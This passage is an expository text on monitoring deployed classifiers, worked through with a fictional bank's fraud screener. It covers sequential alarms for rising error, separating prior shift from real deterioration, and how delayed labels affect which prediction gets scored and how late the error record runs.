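The bank cannot observe either loss directly. It computes an upper bound U on R_ref from labelled payments held back before launch. An ordinary confidence bound is enough for this because the sample is fixed. After each new label, the bank updates a lower bound Lₜ on R_live from a confidence sequence. It raises the alarm when Lₜ > U + ε. If each bound fails with probability at most 2.5%, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, since a false alarm requires at least one of the bounds to be wrong.

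With 100,000 held-back payments and an observed error of 0.90%, the Hoeffding bound would put U at 1.33%. A bound that accounts for the low variance of rare mistakes puts it just below 1.00%. If the bank uses the second bound and tolerates an increase of 0.3 percentage points, the alarm goes off once the lower bound on the live error passes 1.3%.

In a simulation with 1,000 reference cases and a tolerance of five points, Podkopaev and Ramdas also found that variance-based bounds detected harmful shifts more often and sooner. They then tested image classifiers on artificially damaged pictures. For a network trained on clean handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten points, only shifting the digits' position was consistently harmful, though to a human eye this is arguably the mildest of the changes. For a classifier of everyday objects that returned a set of possible labels, only the thickest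 of three levels of fog consistently made the sets miss the correct label too often.

A test for any change in the data might have raised an alarm in all these cases. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) compared such a test with one based on misses in a simulated language-model system. When the distribution of the model's scores changed but the misses did not, the general test raised an alarm in 96.9% of runs and the miss-based test in 0.3%.

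Podkopaev and Ramdas's method needs few assumptions. The loss must be bounded, which holds for the 0–1 loss but not for the logarithmic loss, where the loss from one confident mistake can be unlimited. The live data may drift from case to case, provided that the operator tests the average loss since launch and uses a bound that allows for a changing mean. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to streams with only a few true labels and many machine-generated ones.

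Independence is the assumption most likely to fail at the bank. If a gang uses five stolen cards in quick succession and the screener misses all five payments, the gambler's €1 becomes €32 and the alarm goes off. After the first miss, the next was much more likely, so the bet was no longer fair. Treating each burst as a single case would reduce the problem, but the bank would first have to recognise the bursts.

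### Changes that come late

Suppose the screener's error doubles after a good year, and the bank tolerates an increase of 0.3 points. The average error since launch would stay below 1.20% for another six months. No test should reject H₀ during that time, because H₀ is still true.

The gambler has a similar problem. A year of betting against a healthy model reduces the stake to almost nothing, and after the jump it would take about 290 days just to win back the first euro. Farran's solution is to spread the initial €1 over all possible starting times. The gambler sets aside 1/(t(t+1)) euros for a new bet that begins at case t, and these amounts add up to exactly €1. If Mₜ is the total in play and eₜ the latest multiplier, then

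Mₜ = eₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + 1/(t(t+1))).

The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below 5%. A bet that begins just after the jump starts with a tiny stake, but its exponential growth quickly makes up for that. At the end of the year, the bank would need about 9,400 payments, slightly less than a day's worth, to detect the doubled error. This assumes that the bank knows the old rate of 0.90% and happens to bet on the right new rate.

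Farran applies the scheme to calibration, which a record of right and wrong predictions can miss. If a model becomes overconfident but its decisions stay the same, its 0–1 error doesn't change. Farran's monitor, PITMonitor, finds where each outcome falls in the model's predicted distribution and checks whether the pattern of these positions changes over time. In simulations it detected changes about as often as the best of the established detectors, but it took much longer when a change affected only some kinds of input.

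Shekhar and Ramdas drop the assumption that the old error rate is known. Their method compares two confidence sequences, one computed forward from the start of the record and the other computed backward from the newest case. In the one-sided version for harmful changes, the forward sequence gives the bank an upper bound on the old error, and the backward sequence gives a lower bound on the recent error. The alarm goes off when the recent lower bound exceeds the old upper bound.

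This method guarantees that the average time until a false alarm is at least 1/(2δ) − 3/2 checks, if each sequence fails with probability δ. A bank that checks once a day and accepts one false alarm a year on average would set δ to 1/733. The method gives up any limit on the probability of ever having a false alarm. In return, its bound on the average detection delay doesn't depend on how long the model ran before the change. With forward sequences alone, the delay grows roughly with the square root of that time. Under either scheme, small changes take long to detect, because halving the size of a change roughly quadruples the delay. In one simulated run, the mean of a noisy signal rose by 0.4 standard deviations after 800 cases, and the alarm followed 464 cases later.

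*Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) gives a simpler version, which starts a new confidence sequence at every step and reports a change when no value lies in all of them. The average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps, even if the observations depend on one another, provided the confidence sequences are valid under that dependence.

A limit that Gary Lorden proved in 1971 implies that any detector that averages one false alarm a year needs roughly 4,300 payments to find the jump from 0.90% to 1.80%, even if it is given both rates.

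### A worse model or a different mix of cases

Even an alarm that controls false alarms perfectly can mislead the bank about why the record rose. The table compares an ordinary day with a day with twice as much fraud and a day when the screener misses more of the fraud.

| | Ordinary day | Twice as much fraud | More missed fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Frauds flagged | 80 | 160 | 61 |
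| False alarms | 70 | 69 | 70 |
| Error | 0.90% | 1.09% | 1.09% |
| Precision | 53% | 70% | 47% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 61% |
| Specificity | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

The error rises by the same amount on both unusual days, but the model has become worse only in the last column. On the day with twice as much fraud, it classifies each kind of payment as accurately as before but receives more of the kind it gets wrong more often, and its precision even improves. Recall and specificity distinguish the two days because each is an average over one class alone. The number of cases in a class affects how precisely the bank can measure these averages but not their expected values.

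Prati and de Faria simulated a more extreme prior shift for a classifier with a recall and specificity of 85%. When the share of positives fell from 50% to 5%, F1, which combines precision and recall, dropped from 0.85 to 0.36. Recall and specificity changed by less than 0.01. Accuracy also stayed the same, but only because the classifier was equally accurate on both classes.

They found the same pattern in the Electricity data with a frozen decision tree. The share of positives had a correlation of 0.55 with F1 and 0.45 with accuracy. Its correlations with recall and specificity were between 0.11 and 0.14, no larger than two unrelated series of this kind could show by chance.

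With more than two classes, specificity can change when only the class frequencies do. Suppose the bank separates stolen cards, scams and legitimate payments, and the screener often mistakes scams for stolen cards. If scams become more common, the specificity for stolen cards falls even though the model treats every payment as before. In simulations where each class was confused with only one other, the false alarm rate from monitoring recall and specificity was up to 74 percentage points higher under a prior shift than without one. Prati and de Faria propose tracking, for each true class, how often the model gives it each possible label.

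The bank can split a rise in the overall error into a part due to the change in the share of fraud, q, and a part due to changes in the model's recall and specificity. The error is q(1 − recall) + (1 − q)(1 − specificity). Suppose q doubles to 2% and recall falls from 80% to 70%, which raises the error by 0.39 points. Using the average of the old and new values, the extra fraud accounts for 0.24 points and the lower recall for 0.15. The split isn't unique, because the lower recall would account for 0.10 points if it came before the extra fraud and 0.20 if it came after. F1 depends on the class mix in a more complicated way, so splitting its change in a single step becomes inaccurate when the mix changes a lot. When positives fell from 50% to 5%, the single-step split was off by 38% of the total change. Adding up many small steps reduced this to between 3% and 5%.

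### How well the alarms perform

Prati and de Faria built an alarm from recall and specificity. It squares each measure's distance from its reference value, divides the square by the variance of that distance, and adds the two results. They updated recall only when a positive case arrived and specificity only when a negative case did. The usual threshold for such a statistic gave a false alarm in 8% to 68% of runs on unchanged streams, again because it was checked repeatedly. They therefore simulated unchanged streams and chose the threshold that only 5% of runs crossed.

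The table gives average results for simulated streams of 1,000 to 3,000 cases. DDM used its default settings.

| Alarm | False alarms, no change | Extra false alarms under prior shift | Detected, specificity down 20 points | Detected, recall down 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and specificity, updated per class | 5.4% | none | 86% | 53% |
| Recall and specificity, faded with every case | 5.2% | 6.4 points | 74% | 53% |
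| DDM on the overall error | 6.5% | 4.5 points | 93% | 41% |
| DDM on each class separately | 20.8% | none | 96% | 79% |

The increase in false alarms for ordinary DDM varied widely around the 4.5-point figure. There was no increase when the classifier was equally good at both classes, but it reached up to 70 points when recall was 90% and specificity 70%. The bank's screener is also much better at one class than the other, so a wave of fraud could easily set off a false alarm. Running DDM on each class separately removes this weakness, but its higher detection rates partly reflect a looser threshold, as its 20.8% false-alarm rate shows.

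Falls in recall were harder to detect because positives were scarce. In streams of 1,000 cases, the per-class alarm detected a 20-point fall in recall 19% of the time when about 25 positives followed the change, and 85% of the time when about 250 did. The bank sees that many frauds in two and a half days.

Prati and de Faria repeated the test with real data and frozen classifiers. They drew cases at random from within each class, which let them control the class mix and removed any other drift. The per-class alarm again raised no extra false alarms under prior shift. After they scrambled the classifier's most important inputs, the alarm went off in 90% to 98% of runs.

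These good results disappeared when the cases of each class stayed in their natural order. With the same thresholds, the alarm went off in 68% to 99% of runs on the Electricity and Airlines data before any change was introduced. Thresholds set on naturally ordered data removed these alarms, but the test then missed almost all of the scrambled inputs.

Mistakes that cluster together shrink the effective sample size, which explains some of the unwanted alarms. When Prati and de Faria corrected for the clustering, unwanted alarms on the Electricity data fell from 99% to between 22% and 25%, but the detection rate also fell, from over 90% to between 9% and 29%. They attribute the remaining alarms to real drift in the inputs typical of each class, which constantly changes recall and specificity.

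Many of these alarms therefore count as false only because the experimenters did not cause the change. A test for any change at all will correctly keep raising alarms on such data. The bank would do better to set a tolerance, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do, and apply it to recall and specificity separately, for example by accepting any recall above 75%. The tolerance has to be larger than the record's normal variation, so the bank will miss smaller deteriorations.

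Even a clear fall in recall doesn't prove concept drift. Thieves may have switched to small purchases at supermarkets, which were always hard to tell from legitimate ones. Retraining may not help much then.

### Models that keep learning

For a model that learns in use, the record combines drift in the world with the effect of the model's own updates. Suppose the screener's error was 0.90% in spring and is 0.90% in autumn. Perhaps nothing changed, or perhaps fraudsters changed their methods and nightly retraining kept up. An alarm on this record goes off only when the updates fail to keep up with drift or when an update makes the model worse.

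As a model learns, its recall can also rise and fall with the share of fraud. Recall at any given moment doesn't depend on how common fraud is, even if the model is learning, but a model that has recently seen a lot of fraud may start flagging more payments, which raises its recall while fraud is common. Prati and de Faria warn about this link, and also that their method of splitting a change into two parts doesn't separate the model's adaptation from drift in the world.

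A frozen copy separates the two effects. The bank saves the spring version of the model and lets it score every payment alongside the live version, without acting on its predictions. The change in the live error is then the sum of two differences:

(live error in autumn − live error in spring) = (copy's error in autumn − copy's error in spring) + (live error in autumn − copy's error in autumn).

In spring the two versions are identical. If the copy's error has risen to 1.40% by autumn while the live model's is still 0.90%, changes in the world have added 0.50 points to the copy's error, and the updates have prevented the same rise in the live model. If instead the live model's error has risen to 1.40% and the copy's hasn't changed, the updates caused the rise, perhaps because the bank trained on a batch of wrong labels. The bank should also compare the two versions' recall and specificity,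 since a prior shift can change the copy's overall error too.

Both versions score the same payments, so the bank can measure the effect of the updates quite precisely. Suppose on one day both are wrong on 80 payments, only the copy is wrong on 60, and only the live model is wrong on 10. The copy made 50 more mistakes, with a standard error of about 8 if the payments are independent. Comparing the same error totals from two separate days would give a standard error of about 15. Measuring the effect of drift requires comparing different periods, so that estimate is less certain.

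The copy becomes less useful as it ages, because a large gap between the current model and a two-year-old copy is little help in judging last week's update. The bank can save a new copy every quarter and run it alongside the old one for a while. After each major update, the bank also needs a new reference value for its alarm, measured on labelled payments that the new version has not trained on. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* simulated replacing a model in a system that was meant to miss at most 10% of the time. The new model missed 8.9% of the time when it was calibrated on fresh data, and 15.4% when the old model's scores were reused.

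## Which prediction should be scored when the label finally arrives?

Suppose a cardholder disputes a charge three weeks after the payment. If the bank retrains its fraud model every night, it has replaced the model about 20 times since then, and the current version may classify the payment differently from the one that approved it. The bank could score any of these versions' predictions against the label, and the choice can greatly change the error rate.

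Papers differ on which prediction a test-then-train score refers to. Grzenda, Gomes and Bifet, in *Performance measures for evolving predictions under delayed labelling classification*, use the term for the last prediction, made just before the model learns from the label. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help*, score the first prediction, made when the case came in. A published accuracy for a stream with late labels can therefore refer to either prediction.

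### The queue of pending cases

To score the first prediction, the bank has to keep it in a queue of pending cases until the label arrives.

When a payment comes in:

1. The live model makes a prediction, and the bank acts on it.
2. The bank adds an entry to the queue with the payment's identifier, its inputs, the predicted probability, the decision, the model version and the time.

When a label arrives:

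3. The bank finds the entry by its identifier.
4. It compares the label with the stored decision and enters the loss in the record, under the stored version and date.
5. It takes the entry out of the queue and passes the stored inputs and the label on for training.

At regular intervals:

6. The bank removes entries that have waited longer than a set limit.

In the notation of the first section, the loss for case i is now L(yᵢ, f_a(xᵢ)), where a is the number of labels the model had learned from when case i came in. With immediate labels, a is i − 1, and a three-week delay makes it about 210,000 smaller.

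The bank should store the inputs because it may not be able to reconstruct them later. "Payments on this card in the past day" is easy to compute at the time, but a careless query three weeks later could include purchases the thief made after the prediction. The model would then train on information it never has when making a real prediction.

If undisputed payments count as legitimate after 30 days, the bank's queue holds about 300,000 entries. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues, 2024) describes a real stream of this kind, in which a bank predicts whether a newly added account number will receive fraudulent transfers within 30 days. Most fraudulent accounts are discovered within days, and any account not flagged by day 30 automatically counts as genuine. Only about 0.1% are fraudulent, so at least 99.9% stay in storage for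 all 30 days. This takes little extra storage, because banks must keep transaction data for months anyway.

The queue can be shorter if the bank decides which payments to label. Prati and de Faria leave out cases that the evaluator already knows will never get a label. When labels come from cardholders, nobody knows in advance who will complain, so every payment has to stay in the queue.

Some labels never arrive, so the queue needs a time limit. Prati and de Faria drop a case once its weight in the faded record is negligible. With α = 0.9999, a payment's weight falls to 1% of its initial value within 46,000 payments, or less than five days, so most disputes would come too late. A bank with slow disputes needs slower fading, or weights that start counting when the label arrives. It should also count the entries that expire without a label, because those predictions may have been wrong.

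### Four payments and two error rates

The bank could generate a new prediction with the current model when the label arrives, instead of storing the first one. For example, a fake parcel shop might start charging stolen cards on 1 June. The screener would not recognise the shop until it had learned from one fraud there.

| Payment | Came in | First prediction | Label arrived | True label | New prediction on that day |
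|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, parcel shop | 1 June | Cleared | 11 June | Fraud | Cleared |
| B, parcel shop | 2 June | Cleared | 14 June | Fraud | Flagged |
| C, parcel shop | 3 June | Cleared | 20 June | Fraud | Flagged |
| D, supermarket | 3 June | Cleared | 3 July | Legitimate | Cleared |

The first predictions are wrong for three of the four payments, an error rate of 75%, while the new predictions are wrong only for payment A, an error rate of 25%. Each missed fraud costs €100, so the bank lost €300, but a record based on the new predictions would show a loss of €100.

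The model hasn't seen B's label when it makes the new prediction for B, so it is still tested on B before it is trained on B. But it has learned from A's label, which was unavailable when the bank had to decide about B. The new predictions also break Dawid and Vovk's principle from the first section, because the bank never issued them as forecasts.

They also have a practical disadvantage. If the labels of A, B and C all arrived on the same night, the number of errors would depend on whether the bank trained after each label or only at the end, whereas stored predictions would get the same score either way.

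For a frozen model, the two choices can give different results only if the inputs change before the label arrives, as they may when the model predicts machine failures from the latest vibration readings.

### Continuous re-evaluation

Grzenda and colleagues developed a method called continuous re-evaluation to measure how predictions change while a case is pending:

1. The model makes a first prediction when the case comes in.
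2. After every K labels from other cases, the current model predicts all pending cases again. The evaluator stores each prediction with its time.
3. When the label arrives, the model makes a last prediction before it learns from that label.
4. The evaluator divides the case's waiting time into B equal parts, called bins, and assigns the stored predictions to them. If the predictions within a bin differ, the one that stood longest counts.
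5. The evaluator compares the first prediction, the prediction for each bin and the last prediction with the label, and keeps a separate record for each.

The bins are fractions of each case's own delay, so a payment disputed after two days and one disputed after 40 both count once in every bin. If the bank plotted accuracy by days since the payment instead, quickly disputed payments would drop out first, and the curve could move just because the mix of cases had changed. But nobody knows which bin a pending case is in until its label arrives, so a passenger looking at a forecast on an airport screen can't tell whether it belongs to bin 10 or bin 90.

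The choice of K determines how many extra predictions the bank must make. With K = 100 and 10,000 labels a day, it would repeat its predictions for the 300,000 pending payments 100 times a day. That makes 30 million extra predictions a day, compared with 10,000 ordinary ones.

Grzenda and colleagues compared seven methods on six classification streams. Five of the methods learn from the inputs. The other two are baselines, of which one predicts the most common class and the other repeats the last known label. On the electricity data, the methods had to predict the price movement at least 24 hours ahead. On the flight data, they had to predict at the planned departure time whether a flight to Atlanta would arrive early, on time or late. The other four streams had artificial label delays of 100 to 1,000 cases. The study also used a seventh data set, hourly bike rentals in Washington, where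 the models predict a number instead of a class.

The table shows the most accurate method for the first and the last prediction in each classification stream. A Hoeffding tree is a decision tree that grows as cases arrive. The nearest-neighbour method predicts from the labels of the most similar recent cases.

| Stream | Labelled cases | Best first prediction | Best last prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
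| Electricity prices | 44,204 | Nearest neighbours, 64.4% | Repeat last label, 85.4% |
| Flight delays | 6,227 | Most common class, 48.5% | Nearest neighbours, 50.3% |
| Forest cover types | 24,500 | Naive Bayes, 61.1% | Adaptive random forest, 80.9% |
| Hyperplane (artificial) | 250 | Naive Bayes and Hoeffding tree, 75.6% | Nearest neighbours, 92.8% |
| Loan applications (artificial) | 10,000 | Hoeffding tree, 56.8% | Adaptive Hoeffding tree, 66.6% |
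| Faulty digit display (artificial) | 20,000 | Hoeffding tree, 59.6% | Hoeffding tree, 66.3% |

For all five learning methods, the last prediction was more accurate than the first on all of these streams, by 0.9 to almost 30 points. An operator who scores only last predictions will therefore usually overestimate the accuracy of the predictions people relied on.

The best method also changed on five of the six streams. Two of these changes mean little, because the winner led by only one case on the hyperplane stream and about 20 cases on the loan stream. But on forest cover, the adaptive random forest was ten points behind naive Bayes on first predictions and ten points ahead on last predictions. A team that needed good first predictions would have chosen the wrong method by comparing last ones.

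### A single score for the whole wait

A separate record for each bin is too much detail for ranking methods, so Grzenda and colleagues propose a weighted average called the prioritised performance measure. Let A_b be the accuracy in bin b, where b = 0 stands for the first prediction. The measure is

(w₀A₀ + w₁A₁ + … + w_B A_B) / (w₀ + w₁ + … + w_B), with w_b = (1/r)^(b/B).

The first prediction counts r (which they call α) times as much as the final bin. The last prediction, made when the label arrives, doesn't count. If B = 2 and the accuracies are 60%, 70% and 80%, the measure is 70% for r = 1, 67.7% for r = 2 and 63.6% for r = 10.

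The right r depends on what the predictions are for. Predicted arrival times at a bus stop are equally useful throughout the wait, which suggests r = 1. Bankruptcy forecasts are more useful the earlier they are correct, so they need a larger r. Grzenda and colleagues used r = 1 for flights and r = 2 for the other streams. Four of the methods compare as follows on the electricity data.

| Method | First prediction | Middle bin | Last prediction | Weighted average, r = 2 |
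|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 63.8% | 71.6% | 63.0% |
| Most common class | 57.5% | 57.5% | 57.6% | 57.5% |
| Adaptive random forest | 57.0% | 58.2% | 68.3% | 56.9% |
| Repeat last label | 49.8% | 48.3% | 85.4% | 51.9% |

Price movements persist, so repeating the last known label works best just before the new label arrives. A day earlier, the last known label is too old to help, and the method does no better than chance. Scoring only its last prediction is therefore no use to anyone who has to plan a day ahead.

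The adaptive random forest's last predictions score almost 11 points better than always predicting the most common class, but its first predictions and its weighted average score slightly worse than that baseline. Nearly all of its apparent skill comes from other cases' labels that arrive shortly before the label of the case being predicted.

Later predictions can be less accurate than earlier ones. The nearest-neighbour method's accuracy fell below its starting level for part of the wait. Grzenda and colleagues attribute this to regular cycles in the electricity data, which can make the most recent cases a poor guide to the period the model has to predict.

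### How the last prediction hides the cost of delay

When labels arrive later, the model makes its first predictions after learning from older labelled data. Scoring the last prediction can hide the resulting drop in performance, as Awad and Sengar found when they tested 15 classifiers on 12 streams. After every 100 labels, they repeated the predictions for cases still awaiting labels, and they compared the first prediction with the last stored one. Their main measure was √(recall × specificity), which drops to zero if a model misses one class completely.

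Six of the streams were artificial, with a change in P(Y|X) halfway through. As the delay grew from 2,500 to 20,000 cases, the first predictions generally got worse, but the last ones hardly changed. The adaptive random forest scored 0.656 on its last predictions at every delay. It last revised each prediction at most 100 labels before the case's own label arrived, so by then it had learned from nearly all the labels that arrived during the wait, however long that was. An operator who watched only this score would conclude that the longer delay does no harm.

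On real data, revising the predictions raised the score by up to 0.25 for forest cover, but changed it by at most about 0.01 in either direction on a stream with no detected drift. On a stream of 284,807 card payments, most changes were close to zero. The longest delay in that stream was about 2,850 payments, which the invented bank handles in seven hours, so the result is weak evidence about a three-week wait. In a few cases the revisions lowered the score because the newer model replaced correct predictions with wrong ones.

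### Scoring the prediction that people used

The bank should score the prediction it acted on. Its screener decides within seconds whether a payment goes through, and a better prediction two weeks later doesn't recover the money. Amekoe and colleagues also focus on the first prediction, arguing that asking a model for several predictions of the same case is infeasible in fraud detection or online credit scoring.

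"Infeasible" may be too strong, since a bank with enough computing power could recheck old payments every night. If the new model flags a payment from last week, the bank can still block the card before the thief uses it again. But blocking the card is a second decision with a different benefit, so it needs its own record, based on the prediction that prompted it. Adding its successes to the first record would make it look as if the bank had stopped payments that it had let through.

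When people act on a changing prediction at different times, the operator should score the whole sequence of predictions rather than a single one. One passenger checks the expected arrival time before leaving home, and another an hour later at the airport. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda et al., 2021) gives the example of a newly released app that a model repeatedly classifies as harmful or harmless until the truth is known. Each classification matters to the people who install the app while that classification is in force. If the operator knows how many people relied on each prediction, it can weight the predictions by those numbers instead of choosing r.

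The last prediction before the label arrives is rarely the most useful one. For example, a warning that comes moments before a machine breaks down leaves no time to prevent the damage. But Gomes and colleagues point out that developers can learn from the sequence of revised predictions, even if nobody else sees it, because it shows how quickly a model benefits from new labels. They also note that continuous re-evaluation assumes every label arrives eventually. When some never do, they suggest using only the cases whose labels arrive, though these may not be typical of the rest.

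### Crediting late labels to the right version

Suppose the bank replaces version 7 of its screener with version 8. In the following week it receives labels for 100 frauds, 90 of which date from before the change. Version 7 caught 54 of those 90, and version 8 caught 8 of the other 10.

| Version that made the prediction | Frauds | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 90 | 54 | 60% |
| 8 | 10 | 8 | 80% |
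| Both | 100 | 62 | 62% |

If the bank credited all labels to the version in use when they arrived, version 8 would appear to have a recall of 62%, and the bank might withdraw a good model. Storing the version number in the queue prevents this mistake. Ten frauds are still far too few to judge version 8, since the standard error of its recall is about 13 points.

Each score must be recorded against the model version that handled the payment, which isn't always the newest one the bank has trained. *On the impact of industrial delays when mitigating distribution drifts* describes how quality checks and manual validation at financial institutions delay the release of a new model after drift has been detected. The version record should also include the decision threshold, because changing the threshold alters recall even if the model stays the same.

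A fair comparison also requires that both versions' payments have had the same amount of time to receive labels. If frauds are labeled within days but legitimate payments only after 30 days, nearly all of a new version's first labeled cases are frauds. A screener that misses 20% of frauds would then at first show an overall error close to 20%, even if its true error is 0.90%. Amekoe and colleagues avoid this by grouping cases by prediction time and scoring each group only once enough of its labels have arrived. In their fraud data, the labels for September are complete at the end of October.

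With nightly retraining, each version handles only about 100 frauds, so its recall has a standard error of 4 points. The bank can combine results from a week's or month's versions for a steadier figure, as long as it changed only the training data. Version numbers are of little use for a model that learns from every label, so its evaluation has to use the time of each prediction instead.

Separate records are worth keeping because a newer version may be worse. Amekoe and colleagues found that a model trained once on three months of data did better on average over the following eight months than one retrained every month on only the latest month. They attribute this to the rarity of fraud, which leaves too few examples in a single month.

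## How far behind the present does a delayed record run?

Storing the first prediction lets the bank attribute each mistake to the right version, but the bank still learns of the mistake only when the label arrives. Assume every label takes exactly 30 days to arrive. The bank's record averages the losses from labels that arrived in the last 30 days. On day 0, thieves change their methods and the screener's recall falls from 80% to 50%. It now misses 50 frauds a day instead of 20, which raises its true error from 0.90% to 1.20%.

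| Day | True error | Error in the record | Extra frauds missed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20% | 0.90% | 0 |
| 30 | 1.20% | 0.90% | 900 |
| 45 | 1.20% | 1.05% | 1,350 |
| 60 | 1.20% | 1.20% | 1,800 |

For the first 30 days the record doesn't move, because every label that arrives belongs to a payment from before the change. After that, each day of new labels replaces a day of old ones in the window. The record is halfway to the true error on day 45, and by then the extra missed frauds have cost the bank €135,000.

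With a delay of Δ days and a window of W days, the change starts to show on day Δ, is half visible on day Δ + W/2 and fully visible on day Δ + W. The bank can shorten only W. On day 31 it has labels for the first 100 frauds since the change, and the screener caught about 50 of them. A day's recall normally varies by about 4 points around 80%, so a one-day window would clearly show the fall. The bank could then react after 930 extra missed frauds instead of 1,350, but no alarm that depends on labels could prevent the first 900.

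Repairs also show up late. If the bank restores the screener's recall to 80% on day 40, when the record is at 1.00%, the record still rises to 1.20% by day 60, stays there until day 70, and returns to 0.90% only on day 100. Someone watching the dashboard on day 60 could conclude that the repair had failed.

### Windows over predictions and windows over labels

A "30-day window" can cover the predictions made in the last 30 days or the labels that arrived in the last 30 days. The two are the same when labels arrive without delay. With a 30-day delay, the window over predictions never contains a label, so the bank would have no record. The window over labels is always full, but its newest payment is 30 days old.

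Lengthening the window over predictions to 40 days means its oldest ten days have labels. It then contains the same 100,000 verified payments as a ten-day window over labels, so neither window is more up to date. But if the system that delivers disputes breaks down, the window over predictions gradually runs out of verified payments, while a window over the last 100,000 labels stays full and keeps showing the same figure.

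Prati and de Faria give a rule for the minimum size of a window over predictions. Let p be the share of frauds, Δ the delay counted in payments, and δ the tolerated probability that the window contains no verified fraud. Then

W ≥ Δ + ln(1/δ)/(−ln(1−p)).

The second term is the window that would be enough if labels arrived immediately. For p = 1% and δ = 1% it is 459 payments, compared with a delay of 300,000. For a type of fraud that affects one payment in 10,000, it is the 46,000 payments calculated earlier, so the window must cover about 346,000 payments, or nearly 35 days. The rule only makes it likely that the window contains at least one verified fraud. To estimate recall with a standard error of 4 points, the bank needs about 100 frauds, which at the 1% rate takes another full day of payments on top of the 30 days of delay.

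If delays vary, let F(s) be the share of labels that arrive within s payments. The probability that the window contains no verified fraud is the product of 1 − pF(s) over all ages s from 0 to W − 1. Both formulas assume that frauds arrive independently and that the delay doesn't depend on whether a payment is fraudulent.

### Constant, random and outcome-dependent delays

A constant delay shifts the record by 30 days without changing its shape. A random delay also spreads out any change in it. Suppose the waiting times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, so that many labels arrive quickly and a few take months. By day 21, half of the arriving labels belong to payments made after the change, and that day's labels give a recall of about 65%, which is an earlier warning than the constant delay allows. But on day 60 the figure is still 54%, because labels for payments made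 before the change are still arriving.

If the delay is unrelated to the payment, the record is late but not biased. In one of Prati and de Faria's simulations with no drift, labels arrived about 25 cases late and the record had a memory of 100 cases. Over 30 runs, recall on verified cases differed from the true figure by 0.007 on average, well within the variation expected by chance.

The delay often depends on the case. In the Airlines data, for instance, nobody knows whether a flight is late until it lands, so Prati and de Faria set the delay to the flight's scheduled duration, which averaged 132 minutes and reached 655. Short flights get their labels sooner, so a record of recently departed flights contains too many of them. If short flights are easier to predict, the record overstates the model's accuracy.

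The delay can also depend on the outcome. In the bank data of Amekoe and colleagues, most frauds are discovered long before genuine cases are confirmed. The table shows how this affects a 40-day window over the bank's predictions. The last column shows the reverse pattern, which might occur if cardholders approved their purchases in an app.

| | All labels after 30 days | Frauds after 5 days, legitimate after 30 | Frauds after 30 days, legitimate after 5 |
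|---|---|---|---|
| Verified frauds | 1,000 | 3,500 | 1,000 |
| Verified legitimate payments | 99,000 | 99,000 | 346,500 |
| Error | 0.90% | 1.37% | 0.76% |
| Precision | 53% | 80% | 25% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

The screener is equally good in all three columns. Error and precision change because the class with the faster labels is over-represented, as in a prior shift. If the delay depends only on class, recall and specificity are out of date but not distorted. While the amount of fraud is steady, about 100 fraud labels and 9,900 legitimate ones arrive each day whatever the two delays are, so a window over labels avoids most of the distortion in error and precision.

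One result from Prati and de Faria seems to contradict this. In a simulated stream of 1,200 cases, a fifth of them positive, positives received their labels after 60 cases and negatives after five. Recall was 0.859 on the verified cases and 0.711 on all cases. They attribute the gap to the verified cases over-representing the class confirmed first, but that can't explain an error in recall, which is calculated only from positive cases.

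Chance is a better explanation, because this was a single run. Prati and de Faria generated the scores in a way that implies a long-run recall of 0.8125, between the two figures. With a fading factor of 0.98, each figure has an effective sample of only about 20 positives and a standard error of about 9 percentage points. They also ran the same scorer with two other kinds of delay, and recall on all cases was 0.800 and 0.942. The delay cannot have caused those differences, because recall on all cases is calculated as if every label had arrived at once.

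Their larger experiment used 200 runs of a different simulated stream, again with average delays of 60 cases for positives and five for negatives. The mean error in verified recall was −0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.066 between runs. A mean that close to zero is consistent with the delay causing no bias.

Recall becomes biased if the screener's mistakes take longer to confirm than its successes, which is likely at a bank. Suppose staff phone the cardholder about every flagged payment and confirm each day's 80 caught frauds within a day, while the 20 missed ones wait 30 days for a dispute. A 40-day window over predictions would contain 3,120 confirmed caught frauds and only 200 confirmed missed ones, giving a recall of 94%.

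A window over labels would correctly show 80% recall while conditions are stable, but it misleads when they change. If the number of frauds doubles and the screener still catches 80% of them, each day brings 160 labels for caught frauds but only 20 for missed ones, because those frauds happened the month before. Recall appears to rise to 89%. If recall instead falls to 50%, the number of frauds caught each day drops immediately from 80 to 50. The bank would notice that drop, but a decrease in fraud would also cause one.

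### Counting undisputed payments as legitimate too early

The bank infers from the absence of a dispute that a payment was legitimate, and it may be tempted to do so early to get a more current record. Suppose cardholders dispute a quarter of the missed frauds within five days, half within ten, three-quarters within 20 and all of them within 30. Staff still confirm flagged payments within a day. If the bank never revises a label, its record depends on how long it waits:

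| Undisputed payments count as legitimate after | Missed frauds found, of 20 | Recorded error | Recorded recall | Recorded recall after the fall to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 5 | 0.75% | 94% | 80% |
| 10 days | 10 | 0.80% | 89% | 67% |
| 20 days | 15 | 0.85% | 84% | 57% |
| 30 days | 20 | 0.90% | 80% | 50% |

With a five-day limit, the record shows a recall of 80% after the fall, the same as a complete record showed before it. The recorded error would be about 0.83%, lower than the healthy screener's true error. The wrong labels also train the next model to treat the frauds the screener missed as legitimate.

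The simplest remedy is to score each day's payments only after 30 days, when the bank expects no further disputes. This makes the record accurate but gives up any early warning.

The bank can also keep a second record that always scores payments when they are five days old, and compare that record only with its own past. The five-day recall of 94% is wrong as a measure of the screener, but it would drop to 80% within days of the change, long before the mature record moved. Comparing the five-day record with a reference value from mature labels would hide the drop.

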